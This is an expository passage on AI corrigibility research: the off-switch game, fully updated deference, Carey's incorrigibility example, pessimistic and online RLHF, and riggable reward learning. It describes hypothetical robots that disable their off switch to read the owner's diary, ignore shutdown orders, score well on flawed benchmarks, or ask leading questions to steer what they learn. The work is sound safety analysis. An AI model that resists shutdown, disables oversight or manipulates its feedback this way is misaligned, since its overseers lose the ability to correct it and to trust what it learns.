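Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, applied the same reasoning to a robot that a person may want to stop. The robot has in mind an act worth U to the human, who knows U while the robot has only a belief about it. The robot can

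1. act at once, bypassing the human, which is worth E[U] on average;
2. switch itself off, which is worth 0; or
3. announce the act and wait, so that the human can either allow it or switch the robot off.

A rational human allows the act when U is positive and presses the switch when it is negative. Waiting is therefore worth E[max(U, 0)], which is never less than max(E[U], 0). The difference is the robot's incentive to leave its off switch working. This is Fisher's formula with N = 0 and D = U, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their result to the theorem that information never has negative expected value. For the letters, the incentive is 5 − 1 = 4. The owner's decision takes the place of the answer, and the robot learns from it only whether U is positive, which is all it needs to know.

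The robot's incentive to wait depends on the link between U and the switch. If lightning turned the robot off half the time regardless of U, waiting would be worth 0.5 × E[U], and the robot would do better to act or to stay off. The incentive also disappears if the robot is already certain about U, because it then gains nothing by waiting for a rational human and loses if the human might err.

If the owner presses the wrong button with probability e, regardless of the stakes, waiting is worth 5(1 − e) − 4e = 5 − 9e, so the robot should defer to her if e is below 44 per cent. If the robot is instead 95 per cent sure that she wants the shelf space, acting at once is worth 9.1 and waiting is worth 9.5 − 9.9e, so it should defer only if e is below about 4 per cent. The paper's example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. The car is fairly sure what it should do, and the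 toddler is a poor judge of when to stop it, so the car shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also give a formula for a robot whose belief about U is Gaussian, with mean μ and variance σ². Let π(U) be the probability that the human allows the act and π′ its slope. The incentive to defer is

Δ = σ² · E[π′(U)] − |μ| · Pr(C),

where C is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The second term is what the robot would lose if the overruling were random. The first is what it gains because she is more likely to allow better acts, and it grows with the robot's uncertainty.

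In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, making the robot more uncertain than the evidence warranted strengthened its incentive to defer but made it less useful. The loss was larger when the robot had more acts to choose from. The robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the correct Bayesian belief.

A learner that stores only one number for each act has the opposite problem. If the robot replaces its belief about the letters with the mean and treats 1 as the known value, waiting for an owner who errs at all is worth less than acting, so it will bypass her. The mean reward is enough for planning only once she can no longer intervene. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, prove a version of this for a robot that learns from a person's stated preferences. If the person is only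 boundedly rational, the robot must model its uncertainty explicitly to stay under supervision. They add that people sometimes reverse their choices between options they can't compare. The robot then takes them to be less rational than they are, which weakens its reason to defer.

The human also has to know enough. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an assistant with a script for deleting files. The human knows whether she is running version 1.0 or 2.0 of the operating system, and only the assistant knows which version the script is for. All four combinations are equally likely.

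| | Script for 1.0 | Script for 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, the human's best reply is to allow the script on version 2.0 and stop it on version 1.0, for an average of 1. The pair averages 1.75 if the assistant instead runs the older script without asking and waits only with the newer one. Although the human is perfectly rational, she would stop a script that the assistant knows to be fairly safe.

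Garber and colleagues prove that an assistant can play optimally by always deferring if the human's observations contain everything useful in its own, and by never deferring if its observations contain everything useful in the human's. When neither condition holds, giving the human more information can make the assistant defer less.

The original game also lasts one round, whereas *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* considers a robot with two possible acts and 100 rounds. If the robot proposes the first act and the human orders it to shut down, it learns that this act is bad. The second may still be good, so the robot has a reason to stay on and propose it. The problem goes away if the human can also reply "wait", because a shutdown order then means that nothing else is worth trying. But if asking is penalized, the best robot will still sometimes act without asking.

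### Caution that a designer adds by hand

Designers often want a robot to be careful even when nobody will answer its questions. They then have to change its objective, because a robot that maximises the average reward will shred the letters.

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and others, 2017) treats the reward function a designer wrote as evidence about the true one. The robot assumes that the designer chose it because it led to good behaviour in the situations the designer had in mind. If the designer tested the tidying robot only in rooms full of junk mail, they would have written the same reward function whatever old letters were worth, so the robot stays uncertain about their value. In the paper's own example, a robot encounters lava after its designer had considered only grass and dirt.

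Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, presents this inference as a way to penalise harmful side effects. Even with this inference, a robot that maximises the average over the remaining rewards will shred the letters if that average is positive. The caution comes from a separate step, in which the robot samples rewards that fit the evidence and picks the plan whose worst score is highest. Shredding scores −8 in the worst case and leaving the letters scores 0, so it leaves them.

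Another approach penalises a robot for changing what it will be able to do later. Attainable utility preservation, which Alexander Turner and two colleagues introduced, gives the robot a set of auxiliary goals and subtracts

(λ/N) · Σ_i |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)|

from the reward. Here Q_i(s, a) is how well the robot could pursue goal i after taking action a, Q_i(s, ∅) is the same after doing nothing, N is the number of goals, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose there are two auxiliary goals, to have the letters in order and to have the floor clean, each worth 1 if the robot can reach it. Shredding removes the first and leaves the second alone, so the penalty is λ/2, and the robot leaves the letters alone if λ is above 2. If the designer had chosen no goal that involved letters, there would be no penalty.

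Krakovna and colleagues, in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020), instead add a reward for how well the robot could carry out the tasks it might get next. This in effect adds option value to the reward. It resembles the second term in the result by Turner and colleagues on delayed announcements, which is the average value of the robot's position when the news arrives. The robot then keeps the letters whether or not anyone will ever ask for them, and has no extra reason to find out if they will. The bonus would also give the robot a reason to stop the owner from shredding her own letters, since that removes future tasks too. Krakovna and colleagues therefore count only tasks that would still have been possible if the robot had done nothing.

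A designer who adds such a penalty to the ordinary reward has to get λ right, since a large enough gain can outweigh the penalty. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) instead uses five separate rewards, for deference, keeping the off switch usable, truthfulness, low impact and the task itself. It weights them so that gains on a lower-priority reward can never make up for losses on a higher-priority one. The low-impact reward extends attainable utility preservation to an agent that sees only part of the world.

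### Pessimistic reward models

Developers of language models face the problem in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They train a reward model on people's comparisons between answers, then train the language model to score highly on it. The reward model is unreliable on answers unlike those it was trained on, and training tends to push the language model toward answers that the reward model wrongly scores highly. A common remedy is to train several reward models and lower the score wherever they disagree.

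Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that the usual rules for this are special cases of one formula. If r is the uncertain reward of an answer, the language model should train on

r̃ = −τ · log E[exp(−r/τ)],

where a smaller τ means more pessimism. As τ grows, r̃ approaches the mean. As τ approaches 0, it approaches the worst value that any of the reward models gives. If r is Gaussian with mean μ and variance σ², then r̃ = μ − σ²/(2τ), which is the rule that subtracts a multiple of the variance.

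For the letters at τ = 5, the formula gives −4.7, so the robot would not shred them. The variance rule gives −7.1. At τ = 1 the variance rule gives −39.5, far below the worst possible outcome of −8, because a distribution over two equally likely values is far from Gaussian. Hahami and colleagues point out this flaw but still recommend the variance rule for small sets of reward models, which provide too little data for a finer estimate.

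They also derive a version with the opposite sign by treating the reward as the log-probability that an answer counts as optimal and averaging over the uncertainty. Uncertainty then raises the score, and shredding the letters scores 6.7 at τ = 5. Uncertainty can therefore make an agent timid or bold, depending on the rule its designer picks.

Pessimism can make a robot refuse an act forever without trying to find out whether the act is good. Suppose the robot can ask the owner about the letters at a penalty of 1 and will hear a truthful answer one step later. Asking and then shredding is worth 0.9 × 10 − 1 = 8 if she wants the space, and the robot loses 1 if she doesn't.

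| Robot | Shred now | Ask first | Leave the letters | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximises the mean, expects to learn nothing | 1 | −0.1 | 0 | shred |
| Assistant | 1 | 3.5 | 0 | ask |
| Looks at the worst case | −8 | −1 | 0 | leave |
| Pessimistic (τ = 5), scores each act by itself | −4.7 | −1 | 0 | leave |
| Pessimistic (τ = 5), scores whole plans | −4.7 | 1.7 | 0 | ask |

The worst-case robot won't ask, even though it can plan the whole conversation, because in the worst case the answer is no and it has bothered the owner for nothing. A mildly pessimistic robot would ask if it scored whole plans. RLHF usually applies pessimism as in the fourth row, to the score of a single answer given the reward model's current uncertainty. A clarifying question then gets the reward model's score for such questions, with no credit for what the reply would make possible.

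Most of the recent work that Hahami and colleagues survey lowers scores without trying to reduce the uncertainty. Xu and others (2025) fine-tune the reward model to be pessimistic, and Gupta and others (2025) build pessimism into the language model's objective. Xu and others (2026) come closer to what an assistant does, because they use the reward model's uncertainty to decide which cases to send to a stronger model for judgement.

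Pessimism does have an advantage when the human model is wrong. If the owner answers at random, the assistant that asks about the letters scores −0.55 on average and, a quarter of the time, destroys letters she wanted. The worst-case robot keeps them and scores 0. It still needs a sensible set of candidate rewards, because it only guards against harms that at least one candidate penalizes.

### When there is nothing left to learn

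Option value depends on future evidence, which eventually runs out. If the robot has asked every useful question and still thinks both answers about the letters are equally likely, it shreds the letters, as in the first row of the first table.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and others at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) based an objection to the off-switch argument on this point. They call the objection the problem of fully updated deference.

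1. An uncertain robot accepts shutdown because the human knows something about the reward that it doesn't.
2. It would do better still to stay on, learn what the human knows, and then act itself.
3. Once further evidence is no longer worth the trouble of getting it, the robot maximises the average of the rewards that remain possible, and has no reason to defer.
4. A capable robot can see this coming, so it already has a reason to protect itself from shutdown.

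The second step needs some source of evidence other than the off switch. If the owner presses the wrong button 20 per cent of the time, deferring to her about the letters is worth 5 − 9 × 0.2 = 3.2. Disabling the switch, reading her diary and learning the truth one step later is worth 4.5. With the diary available, the robot should defer only if she errs less than about 6 per cent of the time, compared with 44 per cent without it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues noted this limitation in their conclusion, and *The Veto Variable* (2026) lists it as a condition for deference, alongside a calibrated belief and an informative human.

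The danger is a robot that learns all it can and is still wrong, since the owner may have no complaint about one that reads her diary and gets the answer right. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), an account of the dispute, describes a hypothetical AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour and is unsure only what that colour is. When people try to shut it down, it asks them what the colour is, and then it no longer needs them.

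Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, gives a numerical example. A risky action is worth 2 if θ is 0 and −50 if θ is 1, and a safe one is worth 1. The two values of θ are equally likely. One time in ten, a sign error in the code makes the robot value the risky action at 54 instead of −50. The faulty robot prefers the risky action under either θ, so it takes that action whatever the human does, even if ordered to shut down. This happens in 5 per cent of games and lowers the average score by 2.5, more than the human can gain in the other games.

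Stuart Russell, a co-author of the off-switch paper, replied to the objection in the same Astral Codex Ten post. He said the robot in MIRI's story is certain of something very bad, which could happen only if its designers gave every other possibility a probability of zero. He said a prior that includes the truth, or something within 0.1 per cent of it, leads to a robot that serves people far better than they could serve themselves. Russell also argued that staying on to watch is an act that the robot can propose to the human. If watching is certain to do no harm, nobody should mind, and if it might do harm, the robot has the usual reason to let the human decide.

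Yudkowsky answered that a robot stops exploring when it expects no more useful evidence, which can happen long before it is certain. He also thinks any rule people can now write down for learning human values would settle on an average far from the truth. If someone did find the right rule, the robot would be safe because its goal was right, but it still wouldn't let anyone change that goal.

The disagreement therefore depends on whether the truth is among the possibilities the robot considers. If it is, the off-switch result holds under its other assumptions, and a robot that has finished learning acts well on average; if it isn't, more learning doesn't help. The evidence so far favours taking the second case seriously. *The Veto Variable* notes that nobody can infer both a person's reward and how rational they are from behaviour alone without further assumptions, so the robot can't learn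 the correct human model just by watching. Carey adds that a robot uncertain about everything that might matter would need an intractable amount of computation. Hadfield-Menell said in an interview on AXRP, a podcast about risks from AI, that building today's systems as solutions to assistance games would not by itself meaningfully reduce the risk of catastrophe, because current methods can't track the kind of uncertainty that a dangerous system would need.

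Carey concluded that designers should want a robot that shuts down on command even when most of its code is wrong. In his example, a fixed rule to obey the shutdown order raises the best achievable average from below zero to 0.9. But if the faulty robot can take a route where nobody can give the order, it does.

More recent proposals try to close this gap. Benavoli and colleagues would give shutdown orders absolute priority over the task, so that no gain on the task could justify evading one. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) constructs goals that lead an agent to accept later changes to them, without relying on the agent's doubts about them. A shutdown rule protects the letters only if the owner is there to press the switch. If she is out, the robot must either expect her to come home and answer, or have a penalty like the low-impact term in *Core Safety Values*.

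## Does alternating between learning and acting close the gap?

A two-phase robot shreds the old letters because its plan ignores anything it might learn afterwards. One possible remedy is iterated reward learning, in which the robot alternates between learning about θ and acting on its new belief, without planning either phase around the other. Shah and colleagues examined a version that they named interactive reward learning. On TalkRL, Shah gave the example of ten steps of reward learning, ten steps of control, then ten more of each. He said they had mostly made up the method because people often suggested it might work, but that it doesn't.

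It does fail for the letters and the pie. In other problems, going back to learn recovers much of what a single commitment loses.

### Why more rounds don't produce a crust

If the first control phase comes before the owner has answered, the robot shreds the letters then, and the next learning phase comes too late to save them. In the pie example, Alice is at the office until step 3, and every complete pie has a negative expected value until she answers. The control module therefore does no cooking before then, so the robot can't start the crust before step 4, however the phases are scheduled.

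| Schedule | Crust started | Pie finished | Value at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | step 1 | step 4 | 0.656 |
| Learn until Alice answers, then act | step 4 | step 6 | 0.531 |
| One step of learning, one of control, repeated | step 4 | step 8 | 0.430 |
| Ten steps of learning, ten of control, repeated | step 11 | step 13 | 0.254 |
| Ten steps of control, ten of learning, repeated | step 21 | step 23 | 0.089 |

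Shorter rounds reduce the waiting but can't raise the value above 0.531. In the limit, the robot updates its belief after every step, as did the robot that kept learning in its second phase and still filed the papers at nine. The control module assigns a value of 0 to a finished crust, no matter how soon learning resumes.

Alternating can also get the right result by accident. Suppose a wrong pie is worth 0 instead of −1. A guessed pie then has a positive value, so the control module makes the crust at once. With two steps of control and one of learning per round, the robot asks Alice at step 3, when the crust is ready, and gets 0.656, the same as the assistant. With three steps of control per round, it adds a random filling at step 3 and gets 0.243. The result depends on the designer's schedule, and the next task will need a different one.

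Repeating the task over many evenings gives the robot a better prior, which can lower the value it achieves. This happens when the penalty for a wrong pie is −1, as before, and each round has three steps of control and then one of learning. A robot that thinks the fillings equally likely does nothing for three steps, asks at step 4, and finishes at step 7, for a value of 0.478. If past evenings have taught it that Alice wants cherry 80 per cent of the time, it bakes a cherry pie without asking, which is worth only 0.437. An assistant with the same belief would make the crust, ask, and get 0.656.

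### What a second test recovers

The robot gets no evidence while it waits for Alice. In a bandit problem, however, every payoff is evidence, so an agent that acts for a while knows more when it returns to learning. Committing only once in a bandit problem doubles the regret at long horizons, and *Double Explore-then-Commit* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2020) showed that one more round of testing removes this penalty.

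1. It tries both arms equally often until one looks better.
2. It takes the apparent winner until it has tried that arm T₁ times, where T₁ is much smaller than the horizon T.
3. It goes back to the other arm and tries it alone until its average is clearly above or below the winner's.
4. It takes the better of the two for the rest of the time.

Step 2 makes the lower regret possible. An agent that commits after one test has to allow for errors in both averages, which doubles its regret. After step 2, the agent knows the winner's mean very precisely, and learning it added almost no regret if the choice was right. Only the other arm's mean is still in doubt, as it is for a fully sequential agent, so in step 3 the agent reaches the same certainty with half the regret.

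The test in step 1 can be short because a mistake there adds at most about T₁Δ to the regret, whereas a mistake in a final commitment adds up to TΔ. An error probability of around 1/T₁ is therefore low enough, and the regret from the first test grows with log T₁. When the gap is unknown, Jin and colleagues set T₁ to (log T)², so for very large T the first test adds almost no regret compared with the one in step 3. Whether or not the agent knows the gap, the constant in the regret is therefore half that of a single commitment and matches that of the best fully sequential agents.

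These results hold only in the limit. With T = 10,000, a known gap of 0.5, and the settings that Jin and colleagues prescribe, the agent tries each arm 68 times in step 1, which already adds 34 to its expected regret. Its total expected regret is about 50, compared with about 18 for an agent that commits once, as soon as the evidence is strong enough. Better tuning would probably narrow the difference, but a second test doesn't automatically reduce regret at ordinary horizons.

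The number of rounds also matters when results arrive slowly. In a clinical trial, doctors may wait months to see how a treatment worked, so they can't adjust after every patient, as the UCB rule would require. A batched version of the double strategy reaches the same limiting regret, and the expected number of times it checks the results doesn't grow with T.

Another version, for an agent that doesn't know the horizon, comes closer to iterated reward learning. It works in epochs that end at steps 4, 8, 16 and so on. In each epoch, the agent tests the arm it has taken less often, only as thoroughly as that epoch's length justifies, and then commits to one arm until the epoch ends. For T = 10,000 there are about 13 epochs. The agent never plans beyond the current epoch, yet its regret has the optimal constant of 2.

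This is possible in bandits because acting produces evidence that the next test can use, and committing to the wrong arm wastes one epoch but leaves every arm available. A robot that shreds letters gets no such evidence from shredding them and can't undo it.

### Rounds of preference learning

Iterated reward learning is most widely used to train language models by RLHF, a method that developers trace to work by Christiano and others in 2017. But *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) describes most existing implementations as offline, meaning that developers collect people's comparisons once and never add to them. Offline RLHF is therefore two-phase reward learning. Online RLHF repeats a loop, which *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) sets out in three steps.

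1. Fit the reward model to people's comparisons between pairs of answers.
2. Train the language model to give answers that the reward model scores highly.
3. Draw new prompts, have the updated language model produce pairs of answers to them, and collect comparisons between those answers for the next round.

The same paper lists Claude (Bai et al., 2022) and the LLaMA models among the systems that have used this loop successfully.

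Suppose people compare one-paragraph answers with two-paragraph answers and prefer the longer one 73 per cent of the time. By the choice formula of Jeon and colleagues with β = 1, the reward model learns that the second paragraph is worth about 1 point. If it extends this pattern to longer answers, it will score a thirty-paragraph answer 28 points above a two-paragraph one, and training will push the language model towards thirty paragraphs. But people may like four paragraphs best. A million more comparisons of one- and two-paragraph answers wouldn't reveal the mistake, because none of them would include a longer answer.

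The next round of the loop does reveal it. The language model now writes answers of twenty to thirty paragraphs, people prefer the shorter answer in each pair, and the new reward model gives longer answers lower scores in that range. The best length must then be somewhere between two and twenty paragraphs, and later rounds can narrow this range. Training pushes the language model towards answers that the reward model scores too highly, so the updated model's answers show the developers where they need more data.

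This benefit differs from the one in bandits, where pulling the winning arm also provides evidence with no extra effort. A language model's answers provide no evidence about θ until someone spends time comparing them.

*Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) agrees that comparisons of a model's current answers expose ranking errors that are less visible in a fixed dataset. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) notes that several recent studies suggest online preference learning often gives better results than offline learning, but adds that there are still good reasons to work on offline methods. One obvious reason is that a fixed dataset doesn't require people to be on hand between training runs.

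However, "online" has two meanings in this literature. In *Explicit Preference Optimization*, it means that the language model trains on its own current answers, as in the original form of RLHF. The reward model that scores those answers may be fixed. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) describes how developers train reward models offline on existing preference data, then use them to give feedback in the online phase. With a fixed reward model, the language model could keep writing thirty-paragraph answers indefinitely. Only new judgements from people, or from a source more accurate than the reward model, can correct the error.

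Offline data is still useful as a starting point. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* reports success from training first on a very large offline dataset, then fine-tuning online with a small amount of high-quality human feedback. It also presents an algorithm that uses offline preference data in online learning, even if the data came from a poor judge. Offline data can replace the first test in the double strategy, since that test only has to provide a good enough starting point.

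### Which answers to compare

The loop learns only about answers that the language model gives. Suppose the best response to some prompt is a clarifying question, which the model asks in 1 of every 10,000 answers. If the developers collect 1,000 pairs of answers to that prompt, the chance that at least one pair includes the question is 18 per cent. *General Exploratory Bonus* identifies this as a weakness of standard online RLHF, which relies on the model's randomness for variety and so may never try the best answer. *Large Language Model Post-Training* likewise says that online preference learning can't by itself overcome poor exploration when the model rarely produces the desirable behaviour.

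More rounds don't help if the language model still asks the question as rarely as before. Training may even make the question rarer if the reward model has no data on it and happens to score it low.

One solution is to add a bonus for uncertainty, as the UCB rule does. Suppose the reward model gives answer A a score of 1 with a standard error of 0.1, and answer B a score of 0.8 with a standard error of 1. Adding one standard error gives 1.1 for A and 1.8 for B, so the developers would have people judge B. The pessimistic rules for offline RLHF subtract a penalty for uncertainty instead, and subtracting one standard error gives 0.9 for A and −0.2 for B. Both can be sensible, because mistakenly choosing B does little harm if people will judge it and the next round can correct the score, but much more if the developers are about to release the language model. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations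 of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes how best to apply optimism online and pessimism offline to language models as an open research question.

A bonus for all uncertainty has the same flaw as the question about Martians, because the reward model is uncertain about countless answers that no sensible language model would give. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration* identifies the main difficulty as finding pairs of answers whose uncertainty is both large and relevant to improving the policy. This is close to the value of information, except that the information is used to improve the next version of the language model rather than to choose the next action in a conversation.

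### Errors that return in every round

Iteration corrects an error only if the feedback shows it. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) provides evidence of this from robot simulations in which a language model writes the reward function as code. The language model proposes several reward functions, the system trains and evaluates a policy on each, and the language model then revises the best one. In one round of Eureka, a published method, the language model wrote eight reward functions for a button-pressing task. The policy trained on the best one succeeded 89 per cent of the time, and the policy trained on the worst never did. Revising the reward after seeing the behaviour is clearly worthwhile here.

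The benefit shrank with further rounds. According to the paper, this is because most of these reward functions are weighted sums, and later rounds mainly adjust the weights and leave the structure unchanged. For example, if a reward function has no term for the force on a patient's arm, adjusting its weights will not add one.

Policies with high scores could also behave badly. Two of the paper's authors watched recordings of policies for human-shaped robots that had to walk or crawl. Of 67 trained policies, 9 got more than 75 per cent of the benchmark's reward, and the raters judged all 9 unnatural. Simple scripted policies that hopped backwards or rocked in place did about as well on the benchmark. In another simulation, a robot that had to scratch a patient's itch scored well even though it pressed on the patient's arm at one point with more than 3,000 newtons of force, enough to cause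 severe pain.

Two raters are too few to measure how often this happens, but the cause is clear enough. Methods that use the benchmark score as feedback can't detect errors in it, so extra rounds only bring the behaviour closer to what the score rewards. Methods that rely on an AI model to judge images of the behaviour have a similar problem, since images don't show how hard the robot is pressing. The raters' judgements of whether a policy had completed its task correlated with the benchmark at 0.78 on robot-arm tasks, where success is easy to see, but at only 0.36 on patient-care tasks and 0.26 on tasks for human-shaped robots.

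Even perfect feedback between rounds doesn't give a model feedback during a task. Suppose people ask a language model to translate letters into Portuguese, and 60 per cent of them want the Brazilian variety. The right variety is worth 1, the wrong one is worth 0, and asking a clarifying question reduces the value by 0.1. After enough rounds, the reward model estimates this percentage precisely, and the language model always writes Brazilian Portuguese, which is worth 0.6 on average. Asking each person first would be worth 0.9. Further rounds can't close this gap if people only compare finished translations.

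If people compared whole conversations instead, the alternating procedure could favour a language model that asks the user questions. The procedure would then train a system that behaves like an assistant, as Shah allowed when he separated how developers train a system from how it reasons. The system would still have to use the user's answers within the conversation, since the next round of training comes too late for that user.

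### A scheme that plans for the next revision

In *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021), unlike in the loops described so far, the robot reasons about how its designer will revise the reward. The paper starts from the usual engineering process, in which a designer writes a reward function that gives good behaviour in a few test environments, revises it after finding an environment where it fails, and repeats. Throughout this process, the robot treats the current reward function as the true one. With a self-driving car, the designer may still be finding failures after the car is on the road.

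In Assisted Reward Design, the robot treats each version as evidence about a hidden true reward with weights w*. Given the set of environments M₁, …, Mₙ that the designer has considered, the probability that the designer writes weights w̃ is

P(w̃ | w*, M₁, …, Mₙ) ∝ exp(β · Σᵢ R_{w*}(ξ_{w̃, Mᵢ})),

where ξ_{w̃, Mᵢ} is the behaviour that w̃ produces in environment Mᵢ. This is the human model of *Inverse Reward Design*. The robot's actions are proposals of new environments, and its observations are the designer's revisions. The hidden part of the state is w*, so the design process itself becomes a decision problem with a hidden state, as in assistance.

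Suppose two versions of w* are equally likely for a self-driving car. In one, the designer wants a wide gap when the car overtakes, and in the other, speed matters more. Both versions produce the same driving on an empty road, so the weights the designer writes for that road give the robot no information about w*. They produce different driving on a road with one slow car. If the driving the designer prefers earns 1 more reward there and β = 2, the designer will write weights that produce it 88 per cent of the time. Seeing the revision reduces the robot's uncertainty from 1 bit to 0.53 on average, so the robot should propose the road with the slow car.

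He and Dragan tested this on a simplified task in which a car must merge into the left lane. With simulated designers, the method recovered a good reward function faster than presenting random environments or the most crowded ones. They then asked 14 robotics experts from their own institution to design rewards over four rounds. The experts' rewards caused the fewest violations, such as collisions or driving off the track, when the method chose the environments. The environments it proposed often didn't look the hardest. In one, the current reward made the car crash on a road with only two other vehicles.

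Some proposals revealed failures that no fixed list of violations would have caught, such as narrowly avoiding another car. The robot didn't need a definition of failure to find these cases because it was looking for environments where its remaining candidate rewards disagreed.

The scheme falls short of full assistance in several ways. He and Dragan aim for high reward after deployment, but their algorithm maximises information about w*, looks only one proposal ahead, and isn't given the environments the car will meet. It can therefore spend the designer's time on weights that rarely matter. Even with these simplifications, the robot must solve a planning problem in each round for every combination of candidate reward and candidate environment. With 1,000 rewards and 100 environments, it must solve 100,000 problems before the designer sees the next test.

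Planning for future evidence also ends with development. Once the car is on the road, it drives according to the belief it has. For example, it would not choose a lane that leaves it time to ask a passenger which exit to take.

### From one commitment to full assistance

These schemes differ in how often they return to learning and in how much of that future learning they plan for. A scheme that returns to learning more often doesn't always plan for more of it.

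| Scheme | When it returns to learning | What the plan allows for |
|---|---|---|
| Explore-then-commit, offline RLHF | never | no further learning |
| Interactive reward learning, online RLHF with passive sampling | every round | no further learning, in any round |
| Double explore-then-commit | once | the designer shortens the first test because a second will follow |
| Online RLHF with an exploration bonus | every round | some answers are worth trying for what the comparisons will show |
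| Assisted Reward Design | every round until deployment | the designer's next revision |
| Assistance | at any step | everything the human may reveal during the task |

Only the last of these reliably makes the crust before Alice comes home. *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (2022) describes an assistant of this kind, which advises a person and leaves the decisions to them. It learns the person's goals and biases while it advises, so it can reduce the uncertainty that affects its own decisions.

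*Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose* (2026) distinguishes assistance from active reward learning in the same way. An active reward learner chooses its questions well, but its aim is to recover the person's objective. In assistance, each proposal is a step in the task as well as a source of evidence. The paper adds that people need effort to evaluate a proposal, so an assistant should also consider how easily the person can judge it. A detailed plan for reorganising the whole study might reveal a lot about what the owner wants, but she may not have time to read it, and the robot could learn more from a suggestion about one pile.

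## Can an agent that learns while it acts bias what it learns?

An assistant that learns from its owner's reactions can also act to get a particular reaction. If its reward depends on what it learns, it can get more reward by steering its learning towards a reward function that is easy to score highly on. A two-phase learner can't do this while it acts, because its reward function no longer changes. This is the strongest argument for keeping the phases apart.

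Suppose the robot in the study can ask about the papers in two ways. If it asks "Should I file these or leave them?", the owner answers truthfully. If it asks "You'd like me to file these, wouldn't you?", she says yes if she wants them filed, and if she doesn't, she still says yes nine times in ten out of politeness. As before, filing is worth +10 or −10, the robot is 70 per cent sure that she wants it, and a question has a penalty of 1. The robot predicts her answers correctly, but it treats whatever she says as her real preference and scores itself by that.

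| Plan | Value by the robot's own score | Real average value |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the neutral question | 6 | 6 |
| Ask the leading question | 8.7 | 3.3 |
| File without asking | 4 | 4 |

The leading question gets a yes 97 per cent of the time, and after each yes the robot values filing at 10. So it asks the leading question, although filing without asking would serve the owner better.

### Riggable and influenceable learning

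Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, defined two properties that protect a learning process from this. In their model, the process gives each reward function R a probability P(R | h) once the agent has completed a history h of actions and observations. The agent chooses the policy π with the highest value of

Σ_h P(h | π) Σ_R P(R | h) R(h).

The history determines which R is used, and R then scores that same history. The agent can therefore raise its total either by acting to score well under a given R or by steering the learning toward an R that gives higher scores.

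A learning process is unriggable if no choice of policy changes the average reward function the agent expects to end up with, Σ_h P(h | π) Σ_R P(R | h) R. This must hold from every point in the history onwards. Otherwise the process is riggable.

A learning process is uninfluenceable if the right reward depends only on the environment, and the history merely tells the agent which environment it is in. Formally, each possible environment μ must have its own probabilities P(R | μ), such that

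P(R | h) = Σ_μ P(R | μ) · P(μ | h).

In one example, a child asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and takes the answer as final. Banking is easier, so the banker's reward function gives a reward of 10 and the doctor's gives 1. Whether the child can bias the answer depends on what the parents would say.

| What the parents would say | Chance that the mother says "banker" | Chance that the father says "banker" | Learning process |
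|---|---|---|---|
| The same thing, with even odds on which | ½ | ½ | uninfluenceable |
| Independent answers, each with even odds | ½ | ½ | unriggable but influenceable |
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | 1 | 0 | riggable |

In the last row, the child picks its own career by choosing which parent to ask, so it asks its mother. Suppose asking her takes off 1 point under both reward functions. The child still asks her, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than 1, although asking the father would have scored 1 point more under either reward function. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent with an unriggable process never makes a sacrifice like this, and that any riggable process leads to one under some relabeling of its reward functions.

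In the middle row, the child can't change the odds, but when the parents disagree, its choice of which parent to ask determines which career it concludes is right. Suppose the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor". If a fact about this environment determined the right career, that career would have to be banking, because a child who asks its mother becomes certain of banking. For the same reason, it would have to be medicine if the child's father would say "doctor". No such fact can exist, so the process is influenceable.

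Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. The main theorem is a partial converse. It shows that every unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart that gives the same average reward function after every history, and so leads to the same best policy, though the counterpart may need a larger set of possible environments. The counterpart's reward functions can look odd. In the example with independent parents, the reward function is 3/2 of the banker's function minus 1/2 of the doctor's in the environment where both parents would say "banker", and half of each where they disagree. A child who hears "banker" from its mother could be in either environment, and the average of the two is the banker's function, as in the original process.

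The two versions behave differently once the agent can learn more. The blog post *why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable* explains that an unriggable but influenceable process generally stops being unriggable when the agent can get extra information. For example, a child who overhears what each parent would say can get 10 in three cases out of four, so its average rises from 5.5 to 7.75. In the uninfluenceable version, overhearing the parents doesn't raise the average.

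An unriggable process can also go badly wrong without any extra information. In another of the paper's examples, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent is rewarded if its side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the two rewards without swapping the sides. Each reward is still equally likely, but the agent is now rewarded for losing, which is much easier.

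Armstrong and colleagues trained simulated agents on a version of the parents example in a small grid. The agent had to walk to a parent to ask, and each step reduced its reward by 0.1. The mother's answer counted as correct.

- When the agent knew that the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", it walked to the mother to hear an answer it could already predict. It scored 9.5, whereas going straight to the money would have scored 9.9.
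- When it knew that both would say "doctor", it avoided asking. That left its reward at half of each function, so it took the money, for an apparent 4.9 and a real score of −0.1.
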